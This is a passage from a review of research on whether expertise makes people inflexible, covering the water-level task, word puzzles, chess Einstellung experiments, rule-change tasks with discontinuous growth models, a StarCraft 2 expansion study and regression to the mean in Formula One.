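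In *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026) repeated the Oktoberfest study with a far larger sample and a preregistered plan. They analysed drawings by 200 servers and bartenders and by 170 students and bus drivers. The average error was 9.2 degrees for the first group and 9.5 degrees for the second. A sample of this size had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

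| Group | Correct in 1995 | Correct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waitresses (1995) or servers of any gender (2026) | 25% | 65% |
| Bartenders | 40% | 43% |
| Bus drivers | 75% | 29% |
| Students | 73% | 54% |
| Housewives | 30% | Not tested |

The bartenders did about as badly in 2026 as in 1995. The bus drivers changed most, from the best non-student group to the worst group overall. Only 17 drivers remained in the later analysis, so their 29% is unreliable, but the 1995 sample of 20 drivers was also small. The original result may have depended on an unusually good set of bus drivers. The later comparison group is also weak because nine in ten of its members were students, although adjusting for age, gender and education made no real difference.

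Tenney and colleagues also noticed that the servers seemed less concerned about spilling beer than about getting heavy mugs to the table quickly. If so, the job may not teach the habit that was supposed to cause the errors. Serving drinks most likely has little or no effect on this task, and the 1995 result should no longer count as evidence that expertise does harm. Tenney and colleagues list several works that cite that result without mentioning the contrary 1997 result, including the 2010 article in which Erik Dane set out the theory of cognitive entrenchment.

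### Baseball knowledge and word puzzles

Wiley's own experiments are about knowledge that leads people towards a wrong answer. She used puzzles in which people see three words and have to find a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". Her 1998 article describes three experiments with an adapted version of these puzzles. *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997) describes two experiments from the same dissertation in detail.

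The words appeared one at a time. Suppose the first is "plate". Someone who follows baseball is likely to think of "home plate", the spot where the batter stands. The second word is "broken", and "broken home" is also a familiar phrase, so "home" seems more likely. If the third word is "rest", the answer is "home", as in "rest home". In the misleading version, the third word is "shot", which doesn't go with "home". The solver then has 30 seconds to abandon "home" and find "glass", which gives plate glass, broken glass and shot glass.

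In the first experiment, 24 students tried neutral puzzles, which had no link to baseball, and puzzles that began with a baseball word. Wiley then divided the students by their scores on a 45-question baseball quiz. The second experiment repeated the comparison with half of its 40 volunteers and tested the rest under new conditions. The table gives the share of puzzles that people solved at the first attempt and leaves out the new conditions.

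| | Less baseball knowledge | More baseball knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, neutral puzzles | 50% | 50% |
| First experiment, misleading puzzles | 40% | 15% |
| Second experiment, neutral puzzles | 53% | 64% |
| Second experiment, misleading puzzles | 46% | 27% |

The students who knew more about baseball did worse than the others only when their knowledge pointed to the wrong answer. They were at least as good on the neutral puzzles, so a general weakness at word puzzles is unlikely to explain the reversal. In the first experiment, they also gave wrong answers related to baseball on 31% of the misleading puzzles, against 11% for the other students, although a difference of that size could be chance in so small a group. Each student in that experiment saw only five misleading puzzles. On average, those who knew less about baseball solved roughly two, and those who knew more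 solved fewer than one. The same pattern appeared again with ten misleading puzzles per person, which matters more than the size of the first gap.

One of the added conditions helps to show that volunteers missed the misleading puzzles because the wrong phrases came to mind. Before the puzzles, Wiley gave some volunteers a memory task containing phrases that pointed to the wrong answers, such as the baseball ones. Those who knew little about baseball then solved only 32% of the misleading puzzles, close to the rate of the more knowledgeable volunteers. The memory task did not significantly affect the more knowledgeable group, presumably because they would have thought of "home plate" anyway.

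Wiley also gave everyone a second try, either immediately or after a break. The less knowledgeable people improved more after a break, while the more knowledgeable people improved more without one. She suggests that a break lets a temporary distraction fade but doesn't stop knowledge from coming back when the person returns to the puzzle. Her detailed results don't fit this explanation well. Among the more knowledgeable people who had not done the memory task, the break made almost no difference on the misleading puzzles (they solved 11% of the remaining ones after a break and 12% without). The break made a large difference on the neutral puzzles (21% after a break and 56% without), which baseball knowledge should not affect.

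These people were hardly experts. A score of 15 out of 45 on the quiz was enough to put someone in the high-knowledge group, and nobody in either experiment scored above 33. Wiley notes that she did not study how experts solve creative problems within their own field. She did show that knowledge can interfere even when the problem makes it clear that the first idea is wrong. In that respect, her misleading puzzles resemble Luchins's water-jug problem that the practised method could not solve.

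### Rule changes, familiar tasks and results

| Study | Did a rule change? | Was it the experts' own task? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchant and colleagues, 1991 | No | Yes | Help with learning from cases raised transfer for students and lowered it for practitioners |
| Marchant and colleagues, 1993 | No | Yes | Students and professionals both learned well from the relevant case |
| Huguenard and colleagues, 1989 | Yes, as a by-product of simplifying the job | Nearly | Old routines intruded, but the size of any loss is unknown |
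| Hecht and Proffitt, 1995 | No | No | Servers and bartenders scored lower, which a much larger study failed to reproduce |
| Wiley, 1997 and 1998 | No | No | Reversal on misleading puzzles only |

Bilalić and colleagues object that the water-level and baseball studies, like the bridge experiment, tested experts outside their field. They are right about the first two, since a waitress is an expert at serving drinks, and knowing a lot about baseball does not make anyone an expert at word puzzles.

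The objection is much weaker against the 1991 tax study. Much of a tax practitioner's work is resolving problems in light of earlier cases, and no one had altered the law. If Marchant and colleagues explained their result correctly, a well-practised rule can mislead experts in their ordinary work even when the rules of the task have not changed. But that explanation rests on an unexpected finding and a later division of the expert group. A firmer test would need experts whose skill researchers can rank precisely, and problems with an agreed best answer.

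## Chess players and the pull of the familiar move, 1990 to 2013

Chess meets both requirements for a firmer test. The rules leave nothing to chance, as *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) points out, so results follow skill closely. Every serious player has an Elo rating, a number that rises and falls with results against other rated players. Saariluoma (2001), in *Chess and content-oriented psychology of thinking*, notes that the game is compact and easy to control. A researcher can move one piece to spoil a familiar plan and leave the rest of the board unchanged.

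The experts also play their own game, which avoids the objection that altered bridge was a new game. But because no rule changes in any of these studies, they cannot show whether a deep rule change hurts experts more than novices. They can test the mechanism that might produce such a result, by examining whether a well-practised solution keeps strong players from finding a better one, and whether this effect grows or weakens as players improve.

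### Water jugs on a chessboard

In 1990 the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma published chess versions of Luchins's experiment. Bilalić and colleagues describe two of them. In one, twelve players solved four problems using the same well-known checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot escape. The next position allowed that mate again, but also two shorter ones. Ten of the twelve players missed both. Half the players then practised one of the shorter mates, and half practised the other. When they saw the position again, each group used the mate it had just practised and overlooked the alternative. According to Saariluoma, the only exceptions were a master and a grandmaster (the highest title in chess).

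The other experiment had no practice problems, because the players already knew the tempting solutions from their own games. Saariluoma gave six players positions with a familiar good solution and a less familiar better one. They chose the best solution only 11% of the time and the familiar one 67% of the time. For a matched group of six, he moved one piece in each position so that the familiar solution no longer worked. This group found the best solution 69% of the time.

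The groups were tiny, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the better solutions were not simply too hard. The experiments provide much less evidence about strong players, because only three of Saariluoma's players had ratings above 2100, a little below master level. He had also asked for a checkmate as fast as possible, which gave players little reason to keep looking once they had found one.

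### The smothered mate

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet designed their 2008 experiments to fill these gaps. For the first experiment, they recruited 34 experts, from candidate masters rated around 2130 to six grandmasters rated around 2550. They asked each player to find the shortest way to win, set no time limit and had the players think aloud.

In the position they used, White's queen checks the black king (attacks it, so that Black must respond), and the king moves into the corner. White's knight then checks the king, driving it back out, and jumps aside so that the knight and queen both attack it. The king has to return to the corner. White puts the queen beside the king, and Black has to capture the queen with a rook. The rook now blocks the king's last way out, and the knight returns to give checkmate on the fifth move. Players call this a smothered mate, and young players learn it early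 because it is pretty and easy to remember.

There is also a mate in three. It starts with the same queen check, but once the king is in the corner, the queen moves sideways to the edge of the board, and Black has no defence against its threat to capture next to the king.

In the control position, one black bishop stood on a different square and guarded the square the knight needed, so the smothered mate no longer worked, but the shorter mate still did. Bilalić and colleagues showed this version to the experts who had missed the short mate, and to 24 weaker players who had not seen the original.

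| Players | Average rating | Found the short mate with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | – | 0% |

All the experts, including the grandmasters, noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who found the shorter mate typically searched for 7 to 10 seconds, and those who missed it gave up after 8 or 9, so the stronger players did not succeed by searching longer.

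When the smothered mate was not possible, candidate masters needed two minutes on average to find the shorter mate, so it is hardly surprising that they missed it in eight seconds. Part of the effect may simply be that people stop searching early when they already have a good answer, even if they have been asked for a better one.

But early stopping cannot be the whole explanation, because the familiar mate still slowed players down after it had stopped working. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, compares experts who had already struggled with the original position to a similar group who saw only the control version. The first group took 78 seconds to find the short mate, and the second took 37.

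Other experts greatly underestimated the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve players of about master strength and asked them to guess the results. The players expected 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters to find the short mate, but only 18% and 0% did. The short mate may have seemed obvious to them because they had already been shown it.

The grandmasters' perfect score comes from only six people. The curve that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to the results gives an average grandmaster a 64% chance of finding the short mate. At that rate, all six would find it only about 7% of the time. Either grandmasters are better at this than the curve implies, or these six had some luck.

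### What "three standard deviations" means

Bilalić and colleagues reported that the familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. A standard deviation measures how widely a group is spread around its average. On the Elo scale, where the average is 1500, one standard deviation is about 200 points, so the experts performed like players rated about 600 points lower.

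They reached this figure by matching each group of experts, who had the smothered mate to distract them, with a group of weaker players who did about as well on the control position, which had no smothered mate. International masters found the short mate 50% of the time and were matched with class A players, who found it 63% of the time. Masters (18%) matched class B players (13%), and candidate masters matched class C players, since nobody in either group found the short mate.

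To see how large a gap this is, suppose two players meet and one has a rating D points below the other. The usual Elo formula gives the weaker player's expected score per game as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With D at 600, E is about 0.03, or three points from a hundred games. On this one problem, then, having a familiar mate available cut an expert's chance of finding the better one to that of somebody who would hardly ever beat them.

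The comparison applies only to finding the short mate. The experts still found a forced win, and missing a mate in three does not suggest that a master would start losing to club players. The candidate masters' score of 0% matched that of class C players, but this is weak evidence for a gap of exactly three standard deviations, because complete beginners would also score 0%.

The second experiment is better evidence for the figure. It used 36 new experts, the same 24 weaker players and five positions more like those in ordinary games. Players had to find the best move within five minutes. In one position, a familiar knight check wins material, but sacrificing the queen forces mate in three. The table shows the average share of players who found the best move in the four harder positions.

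| Experts, with the familiar move available | | Weaker players, with the familiar move disabled | |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters and grandmasters | 92% | Class A | 91% |
| Masters | 69% | Class B | 66% |
| Candidate masters | 35% | Class C | 47% |

Again, each group of experts performed roughly like players 600 points below them, and every expert who missed a best move found it once the familiar one was gone. In the fifth position, which was easier, all the experts found the best move despite the distraction. Fewer than half of the class C players did, although all of them could solve the control version.

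### A plan that works, fails and works again

The third experiment comes closest to a change in the rules, because the players had to notice that a familiar exception no longer applied. Bilalić and colleagues chose twelve specialists in one opening, who all knew that its standard plan is to push a certain pawn and that the plan fails if White's bishop stands on a different square. The first position called for the plan, and the second had the bishop on the wrong square. All twelve players solved both.

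In the third position, the bishop was still on the wrong square, but one of White's knights had moved, and this made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but the fifth missed it, as did all seven masters and candidate masters. Most players mentioned the right plan and then dismissed it, so a familiar reason for rejecting a move held them back. The best players were unhappy with their other options too, went back to the plan and saw what the knight's new position had changed.

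There were only twelve players, and solving the second position just beforehand must have made the exception especially vivid to them. Even so, ignorance of the plan cannot explain the failures. The grandmasters seem to have judged the position more accurately, which gave them a reason to reconsider.

### Where the players looked

Players who say they are looking for a better move may not be looking at the part of the board where it is. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) describe an experiment in which an infrared camera tracked the eyes of five experts as they studied the smothered-mate position. All five said they were searching for a faster solution, but they looked mostly at the squares involved in the smothered mate, and none found the shorter mate. When they later learned that it existed, one protested that it must have been a different problem: "I would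 have noticed such a simple solution."

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 novices. The experts had an average Canadian rating of 2223, and the novices were unrated but active club players. Each player had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of twelve positions. Eight were ordinary problems included to hide the study's purpose. The other four seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner, but one of Black's pieces prevented it, and the best move was elsewhere on the board.

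In one of the four, the tempting move was still good, though second best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. These players, expert and novice alike, kept looking at that corner throughout. The other nine experts gradually looked away from the corner and chose one of the best moves.

The novices and experts may have made different mistakes, even though the numbers were the same for both groups. In interviews afterwards, four of the eight novices and two of the eight experts still thought the move might lead to checkmate. Most of the others thought, correctly, that it improved White's position.

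In the remaining three positions, the tempting move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it too. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players have a reason to search again when they see a move fail, but not when it works reasonably well, as in Luchins's two-solution problems.

This comparison rests on a single position with a good second-best move, which every player saw before the three positions where the familiar move was a blunder. Something particular to that position could account for part of the difference. Experts also don't always recognize that a familiar move is bad. In one of the four harder positions in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move loses the game by force, yet experts did worst on that position. A quarter of the international masters and grandmasters missed the best move, as did a third of the masters and 87% of the candidate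 masters. Sheridan and Reingold's blunders were probably easier to recognize.

If the same holds when rules change, an old move that clearly fails should do skilled players little lasting harm, because they will look for another. An old move that still brings tolerable results, or that causes problems only several moves later, would be more dangerous.

### Stronger habits or finer knowledge

These results help decide between the two theories of what practice does. According to the first, people tend to use the routine they have practised most. Grandmasters have seen more smothered mates than candidate masters have, so a simple version of this theory predicts that grandmasters will be the most rigid players.

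According to the second view, practice also teaches players to tell similar positions apart. They learn "chunks", familiar groups of pieces stored with suitable moves. Saariluoma calls a similar idea a "thought model" and gives the smothered mate as an example. Better players have more of these patterns. In memory experiments that Bilalić and colleagues cite, players recall a position less well if researchers have shifted part of it or mirrored it, which suggests that players remember the exact squares. On this view, skill should make players less likely to be trapped by a familiar move.

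Both theories can explain why everyone saw the smothered mate first. The simple version of the first theory cannot explain why success then rose steadily with skill. Its defenders can reply that grandmasters have also practiced the rarer solution far more than weaker players have, enough for it to come to mind in the few seconds that players spend looking again. Bilalić and colleagues accept that this would explain their first experiment.

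They think it explains the second less well. International masters and grandmasters saw the supposedly less familiar solution straight away in half of the cases, masters in a quarter and candidate masters in 9%. If strength of habit decided everything, players should have seen the more familiar solution first. A finely tuned sense of the position could explain why they saw the better one. But nobody measured how often each player had met each pattern, and a solution that most people find unusual may be routine for a grandmaster.

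Stronger players also did better when the best move did not come to mind at once. In the three positions where some players saw it immediately, the international masters and grandmasters who missed it at first later found it 11 times out of 12, compared with 13 out of 24 for masters and 11 out of 32 for candidate masters. Stronger players therefore seem to have an advantage both in their first idea and in the search that follows.

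Bilalić and colleagues draw the lesson for training that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more". Their evidence supports this fairly well for chess problems, but it does not mean experts play in more varied ways. *Quantifying human performance in chess* finds that stronger players use a narrower range of openings, and that players often fail to recognise which opening serves them best.

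The lesson may not carry over to changed rules, because a grandmaster learned to make fine distinctions between positions under one set of rules. If the knight looked the same but moved differently, the most detailed pattern in the grandmaster's memory would still match the board, but the move associated with it would no longer work. Calculating ahead would still help, as long as the player remembered how the knight now moved.

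### Who is easiest to trap?

Perhaps the effect is worst for players of intermediate skill, who might know the famous smothered mate well and the rarer pattern only slightly. A beginner who has never seen a smothered mate cannot be distracted by one, and a grandmaster knows many other patterns too.

The first experiment seems to fit this. Bilalić and colleagues also tried the original position on some players below candidate master, and all of them failed. If we take the success rate at those levels as zero, the smothered mate did not lower the success rate of class C players, but lowered it by 13 percentage points for class B players and 63 for class A players. The drop was largest for candidate masters, at 100 points, and was 82 for masters and 50 for international masters. The grandmasters all found the short mate, so there was presumably no drop for them.

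But a peak like this can appear even if players at every level are equally easy to distract. Let f(r) be the chance that a player with rating r finds the short mate when nothing distracts them, and suppose that the distraction costs everyone the same 600 rating points. The loss is then

f(r) − f(r − 600)

Only players of middling strength have much to lose, because weak players would have failed anyway and very strong players could play 600 rating points below their level and still succeed. This simple model fits the first experiment surprisingly well. The strongest players seemed to resist the familiar solution best because they found the better one more often, but the model suggests that the familiar one may have handicapped them just as much as it did weaker players.

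The model also implies that the peak in losses should move when the problem gets easier or harder, and it did. On the easy position in the second experiment, candidate masters lost no successes, while class C players lost more than half of theirs. On Bilalić and colleagues' hardest position, even a grandmaster missed the better solution. The players most at risk are those who can only just find the better solution, whatever their rating.

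The result of a study that compares only two groups can therefore depend heavily on which groups it compares. With the smothered mate, a researcher who compared candidate masters with class C players would find that the familiar solution lowered the experts' success rate by 100 percentage points and did not affect the weaker players. A researcher who compared grandmasters with class A players would find no effect on the experts and a drop of 63 points among the weaker players.

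## Experiments and field studies that change the rules midway, 2000 to 2026

The chess studies kept the rules the same, and the bridge players had built up their skills over years before the experiment, where researchers couldn't observe them. Organisational psychologists, who wanted to know which employees cope best when their work changes, used a different design called the task-change experiment. They taught everyone the same unfamiliar task, changed its rules partway through without saying so, and tracked each person's scores before, at and after the change.

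LePine, Colquitt and Erez (2000), in *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, gave 73 undergraduates a three-hour computer simulation with 75 decision problems. The rules that determined the correct decision changed after problem 25 and again after problem 50. In an invented task of the same kind, people might judge whether an aircraft is a threat from its speed, height and size. Speed matters most for the first 25 problems and size matters most after that, but the screen looks the same. This change is deep and also unannounced, so people have to work out from their results that something has happened.

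Before the first change, students with higher cognitive ability made better decisions, while conscientiousness and openness to experience, the two personality traits that LePine and colleagues measured, made no detectable difference. After the changes, ability had a larger effect, and both traits began to affect decision quality. If the people who had learned the old rules best were the most hindered by them, the advantage of the higher-ability students should have shrunk.

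LePine (2003), in *Team adaptation and postchange performance*, found much the same with 73 teams. After an unforeseen change, teams did better if their members were higher in cognitive ability, drive to achieve and openness, and lower in dependability. Psychologists usually treat dependability and the drive to achieve as parts of conscientiousness, so a single score for that trait can hide their opposite effects. The successful teams were better at rearranging who did what, and perhaps dependable people are slower to abandon the roles they started with.

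### Separating the fall from the recovery

One score for everything after a change mixes the first shock with the later recovery. Jonas Lang and Paul Bliese proposed a way to separate them in 2009. As the thesis *Adaptive Performance, Cognitive Ability and the Moderating Effect of Task Characteristics* summarises it, their "discontinuous growth model" divides performance into four parts: the level at which people start, how fast they learn, what happens at the change, and how fast they relearn. In its simplest form it is

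score = b0 + b1 × time + b2 × transition + b3 × relearning + error

The three variables just number the blocks of trials. The table shows them for six blocks with a rule change after the third, along with the scores of two fictitious people.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Transition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relearning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
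| High scorer | 50 | 60 | 70 | 58 | 69 | 80 |
| Low scorer | 30 | 33 | 36 | 24 | 29 | 34 |

The first term, b0, is the score in the first block, and b1 is the number of points a person gains per block under the old rules. The transition term, b2, is the gap between the first score after the change and the score the old trend would have produced. The relearning term, b3, is the difference between the rate of improvement after the change and the rate before it. The error is whatever remains, such as luck or a lapse of attention.

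The high scorer starts at 50 (b0) and gains 10 points a block (b1), so the old trend would give 80 in block four. The actual score is 58, so b2 is −22. After that the high scorer gains 11 points a block, one more than before, so b3 is 1. With these numbers, the formula gives 50 + 50 − 22 + 2 = 80 for the last block, which matches the table. For the low scorer, b0 is 30 and b1 is 3. The old trend would give 39 in block four, but the actual score is 24, so b2 is −15, and b3 is 2.

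By this measure the high scorer lost about 50% more than the low scorer, but both dropped 12 points between the third block and the fourth. The whole difference in b2 comes from the progress they would have made if the rules had stayed the same, which was 10 points for the high scorer and 3 for the low scorer. The high scorer never reached the projected 80 points. As a proportion of the score just before the change, the high scorer lost 17% and the low scorer 33%.

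*Understanding Relative and Absolute Change in Discontinuous Growth Models* (Bliese and Lang, 2016) shows that researchers can test either kind of change by coding time differently. If the time variable in the example stays at 2 once it gets there, so that it reads 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, then b2 becomes the drop from one block to the next, −12 for both people, and b3 becomes the rate of learning after the change, 11 for one and 5 for the other. Under this coding, the same scores no longer show that the better performer lost more.

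Both versions are legitimate. An employer who wants to know how far a reorganisation set staff back might well count the progress they would otherwise have made. The plain drop seems more relevant to whether skill makes people fragile. The version based on the trend also depends on a forecast, and a straight line is often a poor forecast because the gains from practice shrink as practice goes on. If the high scorer would have reached 76 in block four, the shortfall is 18, not 22. A straight line tends to exaggerate the shortfall most for people who have been improving fastest.

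### Do more able people lose more?

Lang and Bliese reported that people with higher general mental ability, the ability that helps across a wide range of reasoning tests, lost more at the change than people with lower ability. Later writers often contrast this result with the one from 2000. Under the coding in the first table, it means that people with higher ability fell further below their own earlier trends. It does not show that they performed worse than the others after the change, or even that their performance dropped more from one block to the next.

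The two results can also both be true of the same people. In the first three blocks of the example, the high scorer averages 60 and the low scorer 33, a gap of 27 points. In the last three they average 69 and 29, a gap of 40. A researcher who compared these averages, roughly as LePine and colleagues did, would conclude that the high scorer's advantage grew after the change, but one who looked at b2 would conclude that the change hurt the high scorer more. This may not explain the actual disagreement, since the experiments used different tasks and different people.

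How much people lose when the rules change may also depend on their goals. Howe (2019), in *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task Performance*, ran a stock market exercise with unexpected changes and varied the participants' goals. Some had a performance goal, which was to reach a certain level of results. Others had a learning goal, which was to find out how the task works, or were simply told to do their best.

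When people had a performance goal, ability made almost no difference to how well they adapted, because such goals helped less able participants and hindered more able ones. When people had a learning goal or were told to do their best, the more able mostly adapted better, especially after a second change. Howe explains able people's poor performance under performance goals as choking, meaning they performed worse than expected.

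This suggests that being good at a task doesn't inevitably lead to a larger loss when the rules change. If strong routines were the only cause, it is hard to see why a different goal would remove the larger loss, though people who are trying to learn may be readier to drop a routine that has stopped working. The result after the second change is also encouraging, because people may get better at handling changes in general. An experiment with only one change would miss that improvement.

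Even if more able people always lost more, that would tell us little about experts, because ability applies to almost any task, while expertise comes from long practice in one domain. In a task-change experiment, everyone starts as a novice and has had the same short practice when the rules change, so nobody has a chess grandmaster's stock of patterns or a tax practitioner's long-used rule about deductions.

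An able student may have learned more from the practice and so have more to unlearn, but ability also helps in working out the new rules. Comparing more and less able people shows only the net effect. To separate the two effects, a researcher could randomly assign different amounts of practice, as Crooks and McNeil did with the water jugs, and then compare people of similar ability.

### What a hint can do

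When nobody announces a change, people can keep losing points because they haven't noticed it. Stasielowicz (2024), in *The importance of change communication and state motivation when adapting to changes*, draws on a model in which people first detect or anticipate the change, then identify what it demands, choose a strategy, and revise the strategy as they learn. A low score in the first block after an unannounced change could reflect trouble at any of these steps, and might come partly from old habits and partly from not knowing the rules had changed.

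To find out how much information about a change helps, Stasielowicz had 300 people imagine they were training as new bank employees. They did a repetitive task online, and partway through, the importance of some of its cues changed. One group got no information about the change. A second group read at the start that the requirements might change because of outside conditions. A third group read the same warning and then, directly after the change, a message that the importance of two particular cues had changed.

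The early warning alone did not help much. The group that got both messages lost less at the change and largely kept that advantage through the later stages of the task. So at least some of the usual loss comes from not knowing what has changed, and people can avoid that part when someone tells them. No group received only the later message, so the experiment can't show whether the early warning contributed anything.

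A vague message may help little even when it comes at the right time. In an earlier experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, which Stasielowicz describes, people chose stocks based on cues, and the best strategy changed after 80 trials. Some participants learned that they were moving between the German and American stock markets and that the two could differ, but they hardly changed their strategies. People who hear only that things may be different still have to find out how, and telling them which cues have changed would spare them much of that work.

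The veteran factory scheduler in Huguenard and colleagues' study found that knowing a new rule doesn't always stop an old habit. When people are told about a rule change, they don't have to detect it, so any remaining loss is better evidence of interference from old routines or of the work of building a new plan. Experiments with unannounced changes are closer to many situations at work, but they are harder to use as tests of why skilled people fail.

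### Uniform practice and expert throwers

The history of a person's practice may matter as much as its amount. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants completed six rounds of a task in a consistent or an inconsistent version, and some switched versions after the fifth round. Among the 232 people in this part of the analysis, those who switched tended to score worse than those who did not. The estimated difference in score change between the two groups was −0.386 (95% confidence interval −0.665 to −0.108).

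The disruption was greatest for people who went from the consistent version to the inconsistent one. That fits the idea that practice on uniform cases leaves people less prepared for a change than practice on varied ones. The same result would also occur if the inconsistent version were harder. A better test would have one group practice the consistent version and another the inconsistent one, then give both groups the same new version.

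These participants were still learners, but *Inter-task transfer of prism adaptation depends on exposed task mastery* describes an experiment that included expert throwers. They wore prism glasses that shifted their view to one side, so a throw aimed at where the target appeared to be would miss. Like the artificial horizon in the Crossair cockpit, the glasses change which movement is right for what a person sees, though their arm works as well as before.

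The experts' errors shrank about as quickly as those of two comparison groups, one that pointed at the target and one that threw at it. Once the glasses came off, the experts' after-effects (the errors that remain because the person has adjusted to the prisms) were also about as large as those of the other groups. But the experts' adjustment carried over from throwing to pointing, which they had not done with the glasses on, while the non-expert throwers' adjustment did not.

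Experts and others adjusted at a similar pace, but this is weak evidence that they adapt equally well. The analysis covered about 30 people in four groups, too few to rule out a modest difference. Before participants put on the glasses, the average error was near zero in all groups, so the experts had no advantage to lose on this measure. An average can hide a difference in skill, because throws that miss equally far to the left and right average out to zero.

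### When a video game changes under its players

Laboratory tasks last hours, but a competitive video game can record thousands of hours of a person's practice and then change for everyone on the same day. In *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*, Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues (2023) studied such a change in StarCraft 2, a game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other in real time. On 12 March 2013, an expansion called Heart of the Swarm added seven new kinds of unit. These allowed new tactics and weakened many existing strategies, and even players who ignored the new units had to deal with opponents who used them.

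Thompson and colleagues set out two predictions. If experts judge better than beginners which parts of their knowledge still apply, they should lose less. If expertise is a close fit to the details of a task, they should lose more, because only experts relied on the details that the expansion changed. The chess studies tested similar rival views of practice, but in this study the rules actually changed.

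Volunteers from online gaming communities sent in the files that the game saves automatically after each match. For the main analysis, Thompson and colleagues used 19,312 games from 32 players, each of whom had at least 20 games before the expansion and at least 20 after it. For each player, they fitted one straight line to performance before the expansion and another to performance after it, then compared the two lines' predictions for the first game after the expansion. The difference between these predictions has the same role as b2 in Lang and Bliese's model.

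They measured performance on a scale of leagues, where 1 matches the weakest league and 8 matches professional play. On average the two predictions hardly differed, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.36 to 0.095 of a league, so a large average loss is unlikely. The size of the change also did not depend noticeably on experience. Its correlation with the number of earlier games was −0.038, with a confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.31. With 32 players, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was large, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship in either direction.

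The performance measure is a bigger limitation than the sample. The league scale was based on how quickly a player acts after moving the view to a new part of the map. This speed is a robust predictor of skill in StarCraft 2, and it could be measured the same way before and after the expansion. But a player could carry out an outdated plan as fast as ever. The expansion was a deep change because it altered which strategies worked, and such a change might affect speed less than any other part of an expert's skill.

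Wins and losses would not have solved this problem. The game pairs players of roughly equal skill, so someone who gets worse soon meets weaker opponents and starts winning again. The expansion also affected everyone at the same time, so if all players became worse by the same amount, about half would still win each day.

A second comparison involved a larger change. StarCraft 2 offers three "races", each with its own units, buildings and economy, and most players strongly prefer one. Thompson and colleagues compared games with the usual race to games with another, using 14,625 games from 18 players. Players performed about a quarter of a league (0.26) worse with another race, a small drop compared with the typical level of about 5.

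Here more experienced players seemed to do slightly better. Each additional 1,000 games, or about 250 hours of play, was associated with a performance loss 0.12 leagues smaller, so the loss would vanish after roughly 2,000 games. But the pattern disappeared when Thompson and colleagues counted only one-against-one games from the matchmaking system as experience, and they call the finding neither strong nor especially robust. Players also chose when to switch, and those who had played thousands of games had probably had more chances to practise the other races, so the rules they switched to may not have been new to them.

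Thompson and colleagues also asked StarCraft 2 players how long they had played its predecessor, the original StarCraft. Among 93 players, years with the old game did not correlate significantly with performance in the first few competitive games of the new one (r = 0.157, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.35). The researchers detected little or no benefit from experience with the old game, and no sign that old habits held veterans back.

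### Regression to the mean, and who is left to compare

The main analysis includes only StarCraft players who played at least twenty games of the expansion, so it leaves out anyone who gave up sooner. If the expansion drove away the players it hurt most, the average loss among those who stayed is smaller than the average among everyone who tried it. The effect on the comparison between veterans and beginners depends on who quit. Beginners may quit more easily because they have less invested in the game, but veterans may have more reason to quit if the expansion makes their skills less useful.

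In professional sport, selection also affects the newcomers. After a major change to Formula One's technical regulations, for instance, teams can hire young drivers who have already shown promise in similar cars, while those who would have struggled never get a seat. The newcomers who are hired may look more adaptable than veterans whose teams signed them for their success under the old regulations.

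Even if everybody stays, the best performers tend to fall back. A season's result is partly skill and partly luck, such as an engine that never fails or a rival's crash. The people at the top of the table are there because they are good and, on average, because they were also lucky. Next year they will still be good, but there is no reason to expect the same luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If scores are equally spread out in both seasons, and r is the correlation between one season's scores and the next, then someone who scored x when the average was m should next score about

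m + r × (x − m)

Suppose the average is 50 points and r is 0.7 in an ordinary pair of seasons. The table shows a driver near the top and one near the bottom.

| | Top driver | Bottom driver |
|---|---|---|
| First season | 80 | 30 |
| Expected next season, same rules (r = 0.7) | 71 | 36 |
| Expected next season, new rules that make results less predictable (r = 0.5) | 65 | 40 |

With no rule change, the top driver loses 9 points and the bottom driver gains 6. An analyst who looked only at a year when the rules changed could mistake these shifts for proof that success breeds rigidity. The right comparison is with top drivers in ordinary years. In the example, the top driver loses 15 points when the rules change but would have lost 9 anyway, so the new rules account for 6.

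Those 6 points are a real effect of the new rules, but bad habits need not be the cause. A lower r means only that success under the old rules is a weaker predictor of success under the new ones. Some of the old skill may have become useless, or some of the old advantage may have come from the car. The second explanation is always possible in Formula One, because a team that misjudges the new regulations can give a champion a slow car.

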